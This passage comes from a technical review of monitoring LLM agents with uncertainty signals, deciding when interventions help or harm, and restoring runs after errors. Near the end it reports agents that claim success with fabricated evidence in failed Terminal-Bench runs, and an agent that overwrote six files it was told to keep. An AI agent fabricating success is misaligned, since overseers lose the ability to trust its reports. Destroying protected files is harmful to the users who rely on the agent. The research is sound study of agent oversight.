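Uᵢ is the uncertainty of step i, and Wᵢ is a weight based on how far the agent seems to have strayed at that step. When all weights are 1, the formula is the root mean square, which gives large values more influence than a plain average does. Three invented runs show the difference.

| Uncertainty of the steps | Average | Root mean square | Highest |
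|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps at 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 9 steps at 0.10, one at 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 49 steps at 0.10, one at 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.90 |

The average doesn't separate the first run from the second, and in the third run the bad step barely affects it. The root mean square also falls as the run gets longer. A weight of 3 on the bad step would raise the root mean square from 0.16 to 0.39, so on long runs the result depends a good deal on the weights.

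SAUP bases the weights on how far each step has drifted from the question and how well the agent's actions fit the results. A small statistical model, trained on hand-labelled examples, converts these distances into weights. Across nine combinations of model and question set, the mean AUROC for spotting wrong answers was 0.65 with a plain average, 0.67 with the root mean square and 0.74 with the learned weights.

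Raising the alarm on the single worst step keeps that step from being diluted by the others, but it is noisy because false alarms add up over a long run. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Jiaxin Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of summarising an agent's stated confidence over an ALFWorld run. For an ordinary agent, the lowest value separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.67, the average 0.78 and the last value 0.91. The last value is the least useful as an alarm because it is only available once the run is over. It may also be easy to get right, because an agent that has run out of steps can see that the task is unfinished.

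*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) splits a step's uncertainty into its own part and a part inherited from earlier steps. Suppose that in the delivery-time task the agent writes "hours" in its plan in six of ten attempts and "minutes" in the other four, and always calculates in the unit in its plan. The calculation then has no uncertainty of its own, but it inherits all 0.97 bits of the plan's uncertainty (a fair coin toss has 1 bit).

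Measuring the inherited part exactly would require exploring every path the run could have taken. UProp approximates it by running the task ten times and sampling ten possible decisions at each step. A 20-step task then takes 2,000 generations instead of 20, so the method is better suited to deciding whether to trust an answer than to monitoring a live run.

On tasks in a Linux system, UProp's AUROC averaged 0.771 over five models, compared with 0.748 for the best method that averaged separate step scores. After the first few steps, uncertainty inherited from earlier steps made up most of the total, and leaving it out lowered the AUROC by about five points.

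### Confident mistakes

If the agent wrote "hours" in all ten attempts, both parts of the uncertainty would be zero, and the answer would still be wrong. All these signals measure how much the model's own options vary, so they can't detect a wrong belief that the model holds firmly.

The belief also enters the history that the model reads before each later step. In the website run, the agent's token probabilities were therefore probably high when it started on the pages. This blind spot matters a lot because false premises were the most common cause of decisive errors in the runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated.

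Asking an agent to think again doesn't reliably help. When Jiaxin Zhang and colleagues had agents reflect on steps with low confidence, confidence rose more in runs that went on to fail than in runs that succeeded. Successful runs often started with high confidence, which left less room for it to rise, but reflection also made some failing agents more confident in a wrong plan.

### Different doubts call for different responses

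A high uncertainty score doesn't reveal what the model is unsure about. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a survey of uncertainty methods, distinguish ambiguous requests, gaps in knowledge and limits of capability. In the delivery-time task, the same score could reflect any of these:

| The agent is unsure about | Example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
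| The user's wishes | Whether "average" means the mean or the median | Ask the user |
| The state of the world | Whether the file gives minutes or hours | Read the file again |
| Its own ability | Whether its code handles missing values correctly | Test the code or use a stronger model |

The wrong response to an uncertainty alarm can waste effort or do harm. For example, switching to a stronger model won't reveal which kind of average the user wants, and asking the user about a unit of measurement is a nuisance if the file already gives it.

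*Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (Ziming Li, Huang et al., 2026) found a related problem with using extra computation whenever an agent is uncertain. The extra computation mostly meant trying several candidate actions and choosing the best. The study measured how token entropy correlated with the benefit of this extra computation for three small models in six environments. On FEVER, a fact-checking task, the correlation was −0.16 for one model and +0.43 for another, so higher entropy predicted less benefit for the first model and more for the second.

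Their explanation is that entropy is high either when the agent has several workable options or when it lacks the evidence to choose. Comparing options helps in the first case. In the second, every trial starts without that evidence, and more trials can make things worse.

A direct test supported only half of this explanation. When the researchers gave an agent the relevant evidence at the start of HotpotQA questions, the correlation rose from −0.04 to +0.31, as the explanation predicts. But it also rose, to +0.12, when they restricted the evidence, which should have lowered it. Elsewhere, the paper reports a correlation of −0.33 instead of −0.04 for the same model and task, so the measurement seems unstable.

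### What AUQ, ReDAct and DIAL do when the alarm fires

**AUQ**, the system that Jiaxin Zhang and colleagues built, relies on stated confidence. At each step, the agent writes a confidence score and a short explanation of its doubts, and both stay in its history. If the score is below a threshold, which worked best at about 0.9, the harness holds back the proposed action. The model then reconsiders three times in parallel, with instructions to address the doubts it wrote down. Each resulting action scores

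S(a) = (1/3) · (sum of the confidence scores of the answers that chose a)

Suppose two of the three answers are to open the order page, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, and the third is to search again, with 0.95. Opening the page wins by 0.50 to 0.32. If the winning score is below the threshold and the agent has been working from only its latest steps, the harness loads the full history and repeats the process. With a threshold of 0.9, any disagreement among the three answers puts the winning score below the threshold, because two matching answers can score at most 0.67.

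AUQ raised success from 63.6% to 74.3% on ALFWorld and from 29.3% to 42.9% on WebShop. Keeping the agent's doubts in its history accounted for little of the gain, since doing only that raised success to 65.7% and 31.4%.

The paper reports that AUQ corrected 14.3% of an ordinary agent's failures and spoiled 3.6% of its successes. Both figures are probably percentages of all runs, because the difference between them is exactly the 10.7-point gain on ALFWorld. If so, AUQ turned about 39% of the failing runs into successes and about 6% of the successful runs into failures.

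**ReDAct** gives the agent a cheap model and an expensive one. The cheap model proposes each action, and if one of the token scores exceeds a threshold, the expensive model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead. Piatrashyn and colleagues set the threshold on 100 practice runs, aiming for an average of five calls to the expensive model per run. They also tested calling the expensive model at random steps.

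| ALFWorld, 400 runs | Success | Expensive calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only (Qwen3-80B) | 68.3% | 0 | $9.22 |
| Expensive model at random steps | 76.0% | 1,141 | $13.84 |
| Expensive model when perplexity is high | 79.0% | 1,140 | $15.40 |
| Expensive model only (Qwen3-480B) | 79.3% | 10,425 | $52.44 |

ReDAct nearly matches the expensive model at less than a third of the cost. But calling the expensive model at random achieves about 70% of the gain, and the remaining three-point difference is within the margin of error. Most of the benefit comes from using a better model occasionally, and less from choosing when to use it.

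The perplexity score also triggered most of its calls late in the run. Piatrashyn and colleagues suggest that the cheap model becomes less certain the deeper it gets into a bad run. If so, the alarm is partly detecting the consequences of a much earlier mistake.

**DIAL**, from Ziming Li and colleagues, learns how to interpret uncertainty for a particular agent and environment. During training, it picks steps at random, copies the environment and compares the agent's own action with the one that extra computation would choose. It uses these comparisons to learn weights for several features, including the step number, token entropy and number of available actions. A weight can be positive or negative, so high entropy can count for or against using more computation. When the alarm fires, DIAL tries out or samples several candidate actions and keeps the best.

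DIAL had a higher success rate than six other methods of deciding when to spend extra computation in 16 of 18 combinations of model and environment, and tied for the highest in another. When the researchers reversed the learned weights, success on FEVER fell from 49.8% to 13.0%. But learning the weights doesn't guarantee a benefit. On Plancraft, a crafting task, DIAL succeeded 23.3% of the time with one model, while the same agent without extra computation succeeded 29.8% of the time. Hanwen Li and colleagues point out that DIAL's search ranks candidate actions with the environment's scoring function, which an agent doing real work wouldn't have.

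### Intervening at every step

The results for these systems reflect both when they intervene and how well the help works. To separate the two, Hanwen Li and colleagues intervened at every step except the last in 1,864 successful and failed runs. The runs came from two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld. In AppWorld, an agent writes code to operate simulated apps, and tests check the final state.

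At each step, the researchers tried four kinds of help:

- **Reflection:** the agent's own model compares the current state with the goal.
- **Critic feedback:** a critic inspects a copy of the environment and proposes a correction, or says nothing if it finds no fault.
- **A stronger model:** DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes the next action, and the agent carries it out.
- **Memory-based guidance:** an adviser compares the run with notes on failures in other tasks and suggests what to do next.

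They replayed the run up to the chosen step, inserted the message and let the agent finish. The outcome of helping at step t with mechanism m is the change in the final score:

Δ = score with the intervention − score of the original run

The resulting stepwise outcome table uses about 82,000 continuations. The runs average roughly 11 steps, making them much shorter than those on Terminal-Bench.

Uncertainty was moderately good at identifying failing runs. On finished AppWorld runs, a classifier that used 14 uncertainty measures reached an AUROC of 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen.

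Detecting that a run is failing is a different problem from finding the step where help would make a difference. If a signal is uniformly high in failing runs and low in successful ones, it detects failure perfectly but doesn't show which step needs help. A signal that peaks at the right step in every run does show this, but may not distinguish failing runs from successful ones.

The researchers ranked the 14 measures by how well they detect failure and by how well they locate the helpful step. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen, but with only 14 measures, neither figure is clearly different from zero. Skill at detecting failure therefore doesn't seem to predict skill at locating the helpful step.

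P(True) is the clearest case of a poor failure detector that still helps predict where intervention works. It was one of the worst failure detectors for Gemma, and for Qwen its AUROC was 0.44, worse than guessing. But it was the most consistent predictor of where intervention helped, with an AUROC above 0.5 for all four mechanisms and both models. It was still a weak predictor, and with memory-based guidance its median within-run correlation with the benefit of intervening was only 0.15.

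The best moment to intervene also depended on the kind of help. The runs that the four mechanisms could rescue overlapped somewhat, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.66, but their rankings of the steps within a run were barely correlated (0.02 to 0.19). The ideal step for a stronger model's action may be a poor one for a reminder about past failures.

In the AppWorld runs that help could rescue, intervening helped most in the middle of the run, while the first mistake, as judged in hindsight, typically came in the last third. Intervening at steps judged correct also helped more than intervening at steps judged wrong. One plausible reason is that advice given before a mistake can prevent it, while after a mistake the agent also has to undo it.

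Hanwen Li and colleagues used the table to train their own monitor, VoS, and to compare the alarms from AUQ, ReDAct and DIAL on the same runs. They kept each system's rule for when to act but replaced some of the help it gives, so the comparison tests the alarms more than the complete systems. The table gives success rates for ALFWorld and average scores for WebShop when interventions are made during the run. In the "every run" column, each run got memory-based guidance once, at a step fixed in advance.

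| Task and model | No help | Every run | AUQ alarm | ReDAct alarm | DIAL alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 76.6 | 74.9 | 76.1 | 82.0 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 69.0 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 67.7 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 68.7 | 67.7 | 68.6 | 69.0 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 63.9 | 61.4 | 64.2 | 66.0 |

For Qwen on ALFWorld, all three alarms raised success by 15 to 17 points, but helping every run raised it just as much, so the improvement came from the help and not from the alarm. Only DIAL clearly beat helping every run in any setting, and its lead was largest for Gemma on ALFWorld. On AppWorld, none of the three alarms raised success by more than a point, while helping every run lowered Qwen's success by 9.9 points.

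## Deciding whether an intervention will help or harm

An intervention can save a run that was going to fail, but it can also ruin one that was going to succeed. Whether it helps overall depends on the share of failing runs it saves, the share of succeeding runs it ruins, and how many runs would fail or succeed without it.

### Runs saved and runs ruined

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, compare the same agent on the same tasks with and without interventions. Let p be the failure rate without them. The recovery rate r is the share of failing runs that interventions save, and the disruption rate d is the share of succeeding runs that they ruin. The success rate then changes by

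Δ = p·r − (1 − p)·d

Setting Δ to zero gives the failure rate at which intervening breaks even:

p* = d / (r + d)

Intervening helps overall only if the agent's failure rate is above d/(r + d), where r is the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues and d is the share of otherwise successful runs that it breaks. If r and d are equal, the break-even failure rate is 50%. An agent that fails on 20% of its tasks has four successful runs for every failed one, so r has to be more than four times as large as d for intervening to help.

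In a 50-task trial on ALFWorld, the small model Qwen3-8B failed on 89.3% of its runs. Undoing suspicious actions saved 12% of the failing runs and ruined 56% of the successful ones. The break-even failure rate was therefore 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) = 82%, and the gain was

0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56 = 0.047

or 4.7 percentage points. The interventions ruined more than half of the agent's successes but still helped, because it had so few successes to lose.

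### A critic with an AUROC of 0.94

For the main experiment, Vasudev and colleagues trained a small critic to predict from the steps so far whether a run would fail. It learned from 7,636 steps, each labelled with the final outcome of its run, and reached an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the harness either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or let the action stand and added a generic warning to reconsider. The researchers tested four variants, using each mechanism with both raw and recalibrated predictions.

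| Benchmark | Agent | Success without interventions | Change in points, four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (100 questions) | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | −3.6 to 0.0 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | −7.3 to −2.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | −29.3 to −25.5 |
| GAIA (30 assistant tasks) | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | −11.1 to −3.3 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | −10.0 to −4.4 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | −34.5 to −30.0 |
| ALFWorld (202 tasks) | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | −1.3 to +1.1 |
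| | Qwen3-8B | 5.8% | +1.1 to +2.8 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | −0.8 to +0.5 |

No variant beat leaving the agent alone on HotpotQA or GAIA. GAIA has only 30 tasks, so the smaller losses there could be due to chance, but MiniMax's losses are too large for chance to explain. Interventions helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents usually failed, and even the largest gain there was smaller than the roughly four points the experiment could reliably detect.

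Vasudev and colleagues also estimate how much undoing actions would have helped on HotpotQA if the critic had intervened only in runs that were going to fail. This estimate and the measured success rates together give r and d for each agent.

| Agent on HotpotQA | Failure rate | Recovery rate | Disruption rate | Break-even failure rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 30% | 16% | 9% | 36% | −1.6 |
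| Qwen3-8B | 43% | 18% | 18% | 49% | −2.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 36% | 11% | 46% | 81% | −25.5 |

The paper's appendix gives different recovery and disruption counts, but those would make GLM-4.7 a clear net gain, which contradicts its measured success rates.

The agents differ much more in how many successes they lose than in how many failures they recover from. Recalibrating the critic cut interventions by 71% for GLM-4.7 but by only 3% for MiniMax. MiniMax also got stuck in cycles of undoing and retrying, and the share of questions it never answered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

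In all the disrupted runs that Vasudev and colleagues analysed, the agent would have succeeded within its first two steps if left alone. One agent, asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, immediately gave the correct answer, "gweilo". After three interventions, it answered in Chinese characters instead of English and failed. Allowing interventions only after step 5 reduced the harm on HotpotQA but removed the benefit on ALFWorld. Questions that an agent can answer in one or two steps are also a poor model of a long run, so the experiment provides little evidence about intervening at step 40 of 100.

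The critic may also have been less accurate in practice than its AUROC suggests, since that score comes from runs on only 21 tasks. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B succeeded 51% of the time when the critic chose the steps to undo and 49% when the researchers undid random steps equally often. Part of the problem may be that the critic was trained on final outcomes, which mislabels the sound opening steps of failed runs.

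### What a pilot can predict

Vasudev and colleagues recommend piloting 50 to 100 tasks with and without interventions to estimate p, r and d, then deploying the interventions only if p exceeds the break-even rate by a safety margin. The ALFWorld trial was such a pilot, and it correctly predicted that interventions would help Qwen3-8B.

The prediction was much less reliable for the size of the benefit. In the full evaluation, the agent failed in 94.2% of runs. At that failure rate, the formula predicts a gain of 8 points using the pilot's r and d, but undoing actions gained only one or two points.

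A pilot with few successes can't measure disruption well. The published percentages match 150 runs with 16 successes, nine of which the interventions ruined. With numbers that small, the true disruption rate could be from about a third to three-quarters. A pilot on an agent that rarely fails would have too few failures to measure recovery.

Agents also vary from one run to the next. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task, and a developer runs every task twice without intervening. On average, half of the tasks that failed the first time will succeed the second time, and half of those that succeeded will fail, so r and d will both appear to be 50%. The net change is still zero on average, but the two measured rates, and the break-even point calculated from them, partly reflect random variation between runs.

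Ordinary variation between runs could explain most of the apparent disruption to Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA. The reported figures for choosing the better of two ordinary runs suggest that about 11% of questions would change from pass to fail between two such runs, and about 11% from fail to pass. The interventions ruined runs on 10% of questions and saved runs on 8%. Ordinary variation could not explain most of the disruption to MiniMax, because the interventions ruined runs on about 30% of questions, compared with 11% from variation alone.

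A pilot should therefore include a second set of ordinary runs for comparison. Another option is to randomise the interventions. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) does this by giving each turn with tool calls a 50% chance of review before the calls run.

### The same alarms with different help

Each of the two rates combines the quality of the alarm with the quality of the help:

r = (share of failing runs that set off the alarm) × (share of those that the help saves)

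d = (share of sound runs that set off the alarm) × (share of those that the help ruins)

A more accurate alarm lowers d because it interrupts fewer sound runs. Vasudev and colleagues' estimates imply that an alarm that never fired on a sound run would have turned MiniMax's loss of 25.5 points on HotpotQA into a gain of 4. This suggests they are wrong to conclude that accuracy is secondary to how the agent responds to correction.

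Improving the intervention itself can matter just as much. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor to stop coding runs that seem likely to fail. With its threshold set to stop about 25% of the runs that would have succeeded, the monitor caught 68% of the failing ones. The agent, based on Qwen3.6-27B, then restarted either from scratch or with the option of reusing the stopped run's code edits.

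| After the alarm | Stopped failures saved | Stopped successes ruined | Points gained | Points lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from scratch | 20.2% | 27.5% | 4.6 | 4.4 | +0.2 |
| Restart with the old edits available | 28.9% | 8.8% | 6.6 | 1.4 | +5.2 |

The alarms were the same in both cases. Most of the difference comes from sound runs that the monitor stopped by mistake, because the old edits let the agent resume its good work. The test had only 100 tasks, though each result averages five runs.

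### Feedback that names the error

The generic warning in the experiment by Vasudev and colleagues gave the agent no information about what was wrong. They also tried replacing it with explanations that the agent's own model wrote about the flagged action. This change raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on HotpotQA from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it achieved without interventions, and lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%. A longer message from the same model adds little new evidence and may just make the agent more likely to abandon a correct answer.

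Feedback from a stronger model has done better. *When Agents go Astray* (Gandhi, Tsay and colleagues, 2025) introduced SWE-PRM, a process reward model that gives the agent written feedback during the run. It checks for errors from a fixed taxonomy, such as redundant exploration, loops and failing to stop once the solution is ready. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, SWE-PRM raised the success rate from 40.0% to 50.6%, at an added cost starting at about $0.20. Feedback based on the taxonomy worked better than both feedback without it and exact instructions on what to do next.

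Chenyu Wang and colleagues later tested SWE-PRM on three newer agents, with Claude Sonnet 4 giving the feedback, at $0.12 to $0.15 per task. The last column below shows the formula's result with r = 28% and d = 18% for every agent, values chosen here to fit the four results.

| Agent | Success without SWE-PRM | Success with SWE-PRM | Change in points | Change if r = 28%, d = 18% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
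| Original study | 40.0% | 50.6% | +10.6 | +9.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2% | 52.4% | +4.2 | +5.8 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 62.2% | 63.0% | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6% | 63.4% | −3.2 | −2.6 |

Gains from feedback could fall as agents get stronger even if stronger agents use it just as well, because they have fewer failures to fix and more successes to lose. Chenyu Wang and colleagues prefer the explanation that feedback disrupts a strong agent's reasoning, but four results can't settle the question. If the failure rate explains the drop, the same strong agent could still benefit from feedback on harder work, where it fails more often.

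Indiscriminate help can harm even an agent that fails often. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses a failure, cites the evidence for it and gives the agent up to five lessons from past recoveries. On WebShop, a weak agent scored 0.170 out of 1 without help and 0.468 with Sentry. Without the check for whether help was needed, the score fell to 0.136, below that of the unaided agent.

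They also copied 200 runs just before Sentry gave its guidance and continued each run with and without the guidance. The guided copy scored better in 74 cases, the same in 101 and worse in 25. If the guidance had no effect, better and worse results would be about equally common, so this is good evidence that the guidance itself helped.

The choice of reviewer also matters. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), a second model reviews each tool call before it runs. The ratio of benefit to harm was 3 to 1 with o3-mini as the reviewer and 2.1 to 1 with GPT-4o. If these figures are ratios of r to d, the break-even failure rate is 25% with o3-mini and 32% with GPT-4o.

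Evidence from everyday use is more modest. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested taxonomy-based guidance on half of the traffic to Meta's coding assistant for 15 days. A language model judged that a single intervention resolved the problem 91% of the time, but that figure may include agents that would have recovered anyway. The randomised comparison, which accounts for this, showed that guidance reduced the share of failed tool calls from 5.29% to 5.07% and the number of times engineers stepped in by 4.2%. The study doesn't report whether agents completed more tasks.

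### Predicting the benefit of help

Two runs can have the same risk of failure and need opposite responses. Suppose two agents each have a 10% chance of success if they continue alone. A stronger model could raise the first agent's chance to 60%, but the second has already destroyed the only copy of a file it needs, and no help will make a difference. A perfectly calibrated failure score is 90% in both cases. The decision should depend instead on the difference that help would make:

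benefit = expected score with help − expected score without help

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) copied ALFWorld runs partway through and tried each option to see which worked best. Among states with a failure score above 0.7, intervening was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. Recalibrating the score can't separate these cases because it doesn't change how they rank.

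The study then tested, on 300 new tasks, two controllers that could hand a run from a small agent to GPT-5.4. The controller that relied on failure risk handed over 48% of runs, and 37% of all runs succeeded. The controller trained on the measured outcomes handed over 35%, and 45% of all runs succeeded. This second controller could also abandon a task, but it scored only slightly better than quitting every task at the start, because the scoring penalised failure as heavily as it rewarded success.

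VoS, the monitor that Hanwen Li and colleagues trained on their stepwise outcome table, also predicts the benefit of help. It estimates V(t), the expected change in the final score if the agent gets help at step t, from 14 uncertainty measures and the step number. The help is always memory-based guidance. During a run, VoS intervenes at the first step, from step 3 onwards, where

V(t) ≥ θ

The researchers set the threshold θ from a harm budget, the maximum share of successful runs that VoS may disturb. For each successful training run, they record the highest V(t) at any step. With 200 such runs and a 10% budget, they set θ so that V(t) reaches it in only 20 of them. Because each run counts once, false alarms don't add up across steps as they would with a per-step limit. The researchers choose a budget between 5% and 30% based on training results. On new tasks, the share of successful runs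 disturbed can still exceed the budget.

The budget matters because help can make a run fail that would otherwise have succeeded. On AppWorld, helping at a random step turned up to 32% of Qwen3.6-35B's successes into failures, depending on the kind of help. The agent succeeded in 65.5% of runs, so at the 32% rate, helping in every run would turn success into failure in 21% of all runs. With a 10% budget, this would fall to about 2%.

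VoS improved results in all 12 combinations of benchmark, agent and timing, by 1.0 to 25.9 points and 7.8 on average. In half of these, VoS waited until the run was over and then returned to the best step. In the other half, it had to act during the run, and the average gain was 6.9 points. Qwen on ALFWorld accounts for nearly half of the total gain, and without it the average is 4.9 points. Removing the harm budget made results worse in nine of the 12 combinations.

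Some of the gain could come from giving the agent another try, so the researchers subtracted the gain from re-running from the same step without any message. After that subtraction, VoS still gained about 5 points for Gemma on AppWorld and 16 to 17 for Qwen on ALFWorld. It showed no gain for Qwen on AppWorld when it acted during the run.

The main drawback of VoS is that its training data must include measured outcomes for each agent, type of task and kind of help. It also needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. In a separate ALFWorld test, Chubin Zhang and colleagues kept 92% of their gain with a quarter of the extra continuations by choosing the most informative ones, so it may be possible to reduce the amount of data needed.

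### Choosing among finished runs

A developer can avoid disrupting a run by letting the agent attempt the task more than once and keeping the best result. On HotpotQA, Vasudev and colleagues estimate that always choosing the better of two finished runs would gain 7 to 11 points, compared with 4 to 8 for undoing actions only in runs that were going to fail.

Real verifiers don't choose perfectly. When only one of two runs had succeeded, the critic picked it in seven of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and two of eight for Qwen3-8B. But a better verifier can produce a substantial gain, as Rahman and colleagues showed by using Scout to choose among finished runs on Terminal-Bench.

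A second complete run roughly doubles the compute. In the test with Qwen3.6-27B, restarting only suspicious runs with their old edits increased token use by 44%. Repeated attempts, like sampled continuations, also need an environment that can be copied or reset.

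## Repairing a run after an error is found

By the time someone finds an error, it may have affected the agent's plan, its beliefs, its files, and systems outside its control. Each repair fixes only some of these.

| Response | What it undoes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Retry the step | A passing fault, such as a dropped connection | The plan, the agent's beliefs and anything the first attempt did |
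| Replan | The intended next actions | The beliefs behind the old plan and all changes made so far |
| Restore an earlier state | Changes to the agent's history and files since that point | Effects elsewhere, and any cause older than the restored state |
| Correct a stored belief | The false premise | Whatever the agent did while it held the belief |
| Compensate | Some outside effects, for example through a refund | The fact that they happened, and anything irreversible |
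| End the run | Nothing | Everything, though the damage stops growing |

Some errors need several of these at once. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to repair an astronomy library and then catalogue a set of image files. Six of the files were deliberately malformed and had to stay unchanged. The agent ran the catalogue program in the wrong mode, which overwrote all six with valid images.

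After running a program destroyed six files, an agent that carried on made new malformed files, but their contents didn't match the originals. Another agent restarted from the beginning after each failure. This restored the originals but lost its finished library repairs, and none of its 26 restarts met every requirement. An agent using the AgentRewind system went back to the point just before it ran the program, with a note that the mode it had used destroys files. It kept the library repairs, recovered the six files and completed the task.

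The recreated files also show that a repair can look complete when it isn't. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) therefore tests a repair by replaying the remaining actions of a known run from the repaired state and checking whether they still produce the original outcome.

### What agents do when left alone

*CUA-Recovery* (2026) tested how well agents that operate desktop apps take over a run that has already gone wrong. It placed six agents in 2,250 faulty states. At best, an agent recognised the inherited error 44.0% of the time and completed 25.5% of tasks within three attempts. Training on examples of recovery raised one model's average recognition rate from 19.9% to 35.2%.

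Zhao and colleagues recorded what agents on Terminal-Bench mainly did after lock-in. They count every step from that point on as wasted, because none of these runs recovered.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running checks that could no longer change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repairing the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
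| Giving up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claiming success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents repaired the wrong problem or repeated themselves in 39% of failed runs, and these runs account for 68% of the wasted steps. Many of these agents had detected that something was wrong, so a correct diagnosis would probably have helped them more than another warning.

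Fabricated success appeared in 26% of failed runs, including runs where it wasn't the main behaviour. In 84% of cases it began at or after lock-in, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that it is a response to failure, not a cause of it. The evidence for this is weaker when fabrication and lock-in happen at the same step, because making up a result may be how the agent stops trying to get a real one. Either way, an agent's own claim of success is poor evidence that a late repair worked.

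### New plans built on old beliefs

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed multi-agent runs. In 34 of them, agents responded to a suspected problem, usually by replanning or retrying. No response fully removed the faulty state, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the agent to loop, so the loop returned in another form.

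The study found no successful repairs largely because of its design. For each failed run, the annotation traced an error whose consequences lasted until the failure, which excluded any error the agents had fully repaired. The study therefore shows how repairs fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often they fail.

In the invented delivery-time task, an agent might notice an implausible average and recalculate it with different code. If its notes still mislabel the times as hours, the new average will be wrong too. To repair the run, the agent has to correct the unit in its notes and redo everything that relied on the wrong one.

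Wang and colleagues also had Claude judge whether restoring the agents to just before the error would have been enough. Claude judged that it would have been in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the plan, the task description or the stopping rule was at fault, so the agents would probably have repeated the error. In the other four, the error had spread to shared state that a local restore doesn't reach. These judgements are untested, and a restored agent might choose differently if it knew what had gone wrong.

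Qi and colleagues re-ran failed tasks from the start with a diagnosis of the critical error in the agent's instructions. Average success rose by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 7.2 points when the diagnosis came from general self-reflection. Part of both gains must come from having a second attempt, but the experiment had no re-runs without feedback to measure how much.

A second experiment avoided this problem by giving an agent the lessons from one third of the tasks and testing it on the rest. Success rose by 5.7 percentage points on average, but that is only ten more successes in 176 tasks, so the gain could be partly due to chance.

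### Restoring files, history and a lesson together

AgentRewind saves the agent's history and working folder before each model call. When the agent decides it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about the failed attempt. The system then restores the history and files from that checkpoint and adds the note.

Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 engineering tasks. After each submission, a checker told the agent the first requirement it had failed, and the run ended after five failures in a row on the same requirement. The researchers also removed each part of the system in turn.

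| What the agent could restore or keep | Success |
|---|---|
| No restore, continue from the current state | 62.2% |
| Files and history restored, with a note | 87.8% |
| History restored, with a note, but files left as they were | 43.9% |
| Files restored, with a note, but history left as it was | 65.9% |
| Files and history restored, without a note | 51.2% |

Restoring the history without the files was worse than restoring neither, presumably because the agent's record no longer matched its files. Leaving out the note was also worse than continuing, probably because the agent repeated its mistakes.

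The researchers also took 50 runs that had already failed five times in a row and continued each one with and without AgentRewind, giving both versions the same request to try something different. AgentRewind rescued 15 runs, while continuing without it rescued four. This is strong evidence that restoring helps an agent that is stuck. But *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made similar comparisons from identical states and found that recovery rescues some runs and disrupts others.

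These agents benefited from the checker's feedback, which they would often lack in ordinary work. The gain was also smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents completed 83.1% of tasks with AgentRewind and 78.7% without it, a difference of four tasks. Agents that restarted from the beginning with notes completed only 70.8%.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, found a similar benefit from combining a restore with a lesson. On simulated science tasks, an agent based on DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 67.9% of the time without a recovery system, 69.4% with restores alone, 70.5% with lessons alone and 76.8% with both. The first two gains are small enough to be chance, but the combined gain is more convincing.

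The lesson an agent keeps after a restore must not include beliefs that the restore has made false. Suppose an agent finds a key in a drawer, picks it up, and is then restored to a point before it opened the drawer. "The key is in the drawer" is true again and worth keeping, but "I am holding the key" is now false. Yu and colleagues' system keeps knowledge of the environment and the history of past attempts, but takes the agent's current situation only from the restored checkpoint. The agent should recheck any observation that depended on an action the restore has undone.

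To choose a restore point, Yu and colleagues' system first narrows the run to a range of steps likely to contain the cause of the error, then picks the latest checkpoint in that range where the cause is absent. In the website run, restoring to just before Git's error message would have left the agent in the wrong folder, so the restore had to go back to before step 2.

In Yu and colleagues' experiments, choosing the checkpoint this way worked better than returning to the start. Neither they nor Zhuang and colleagues compared it with restoring to just before the symptom, so that part of the rule is based on reasoning alone. Since even good judges often misplace the first mistake by several steps, it is probably safer to restore slightly too early and redo a few good steps than to restore too late and keep the fault.

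### Payments, messages and deletions

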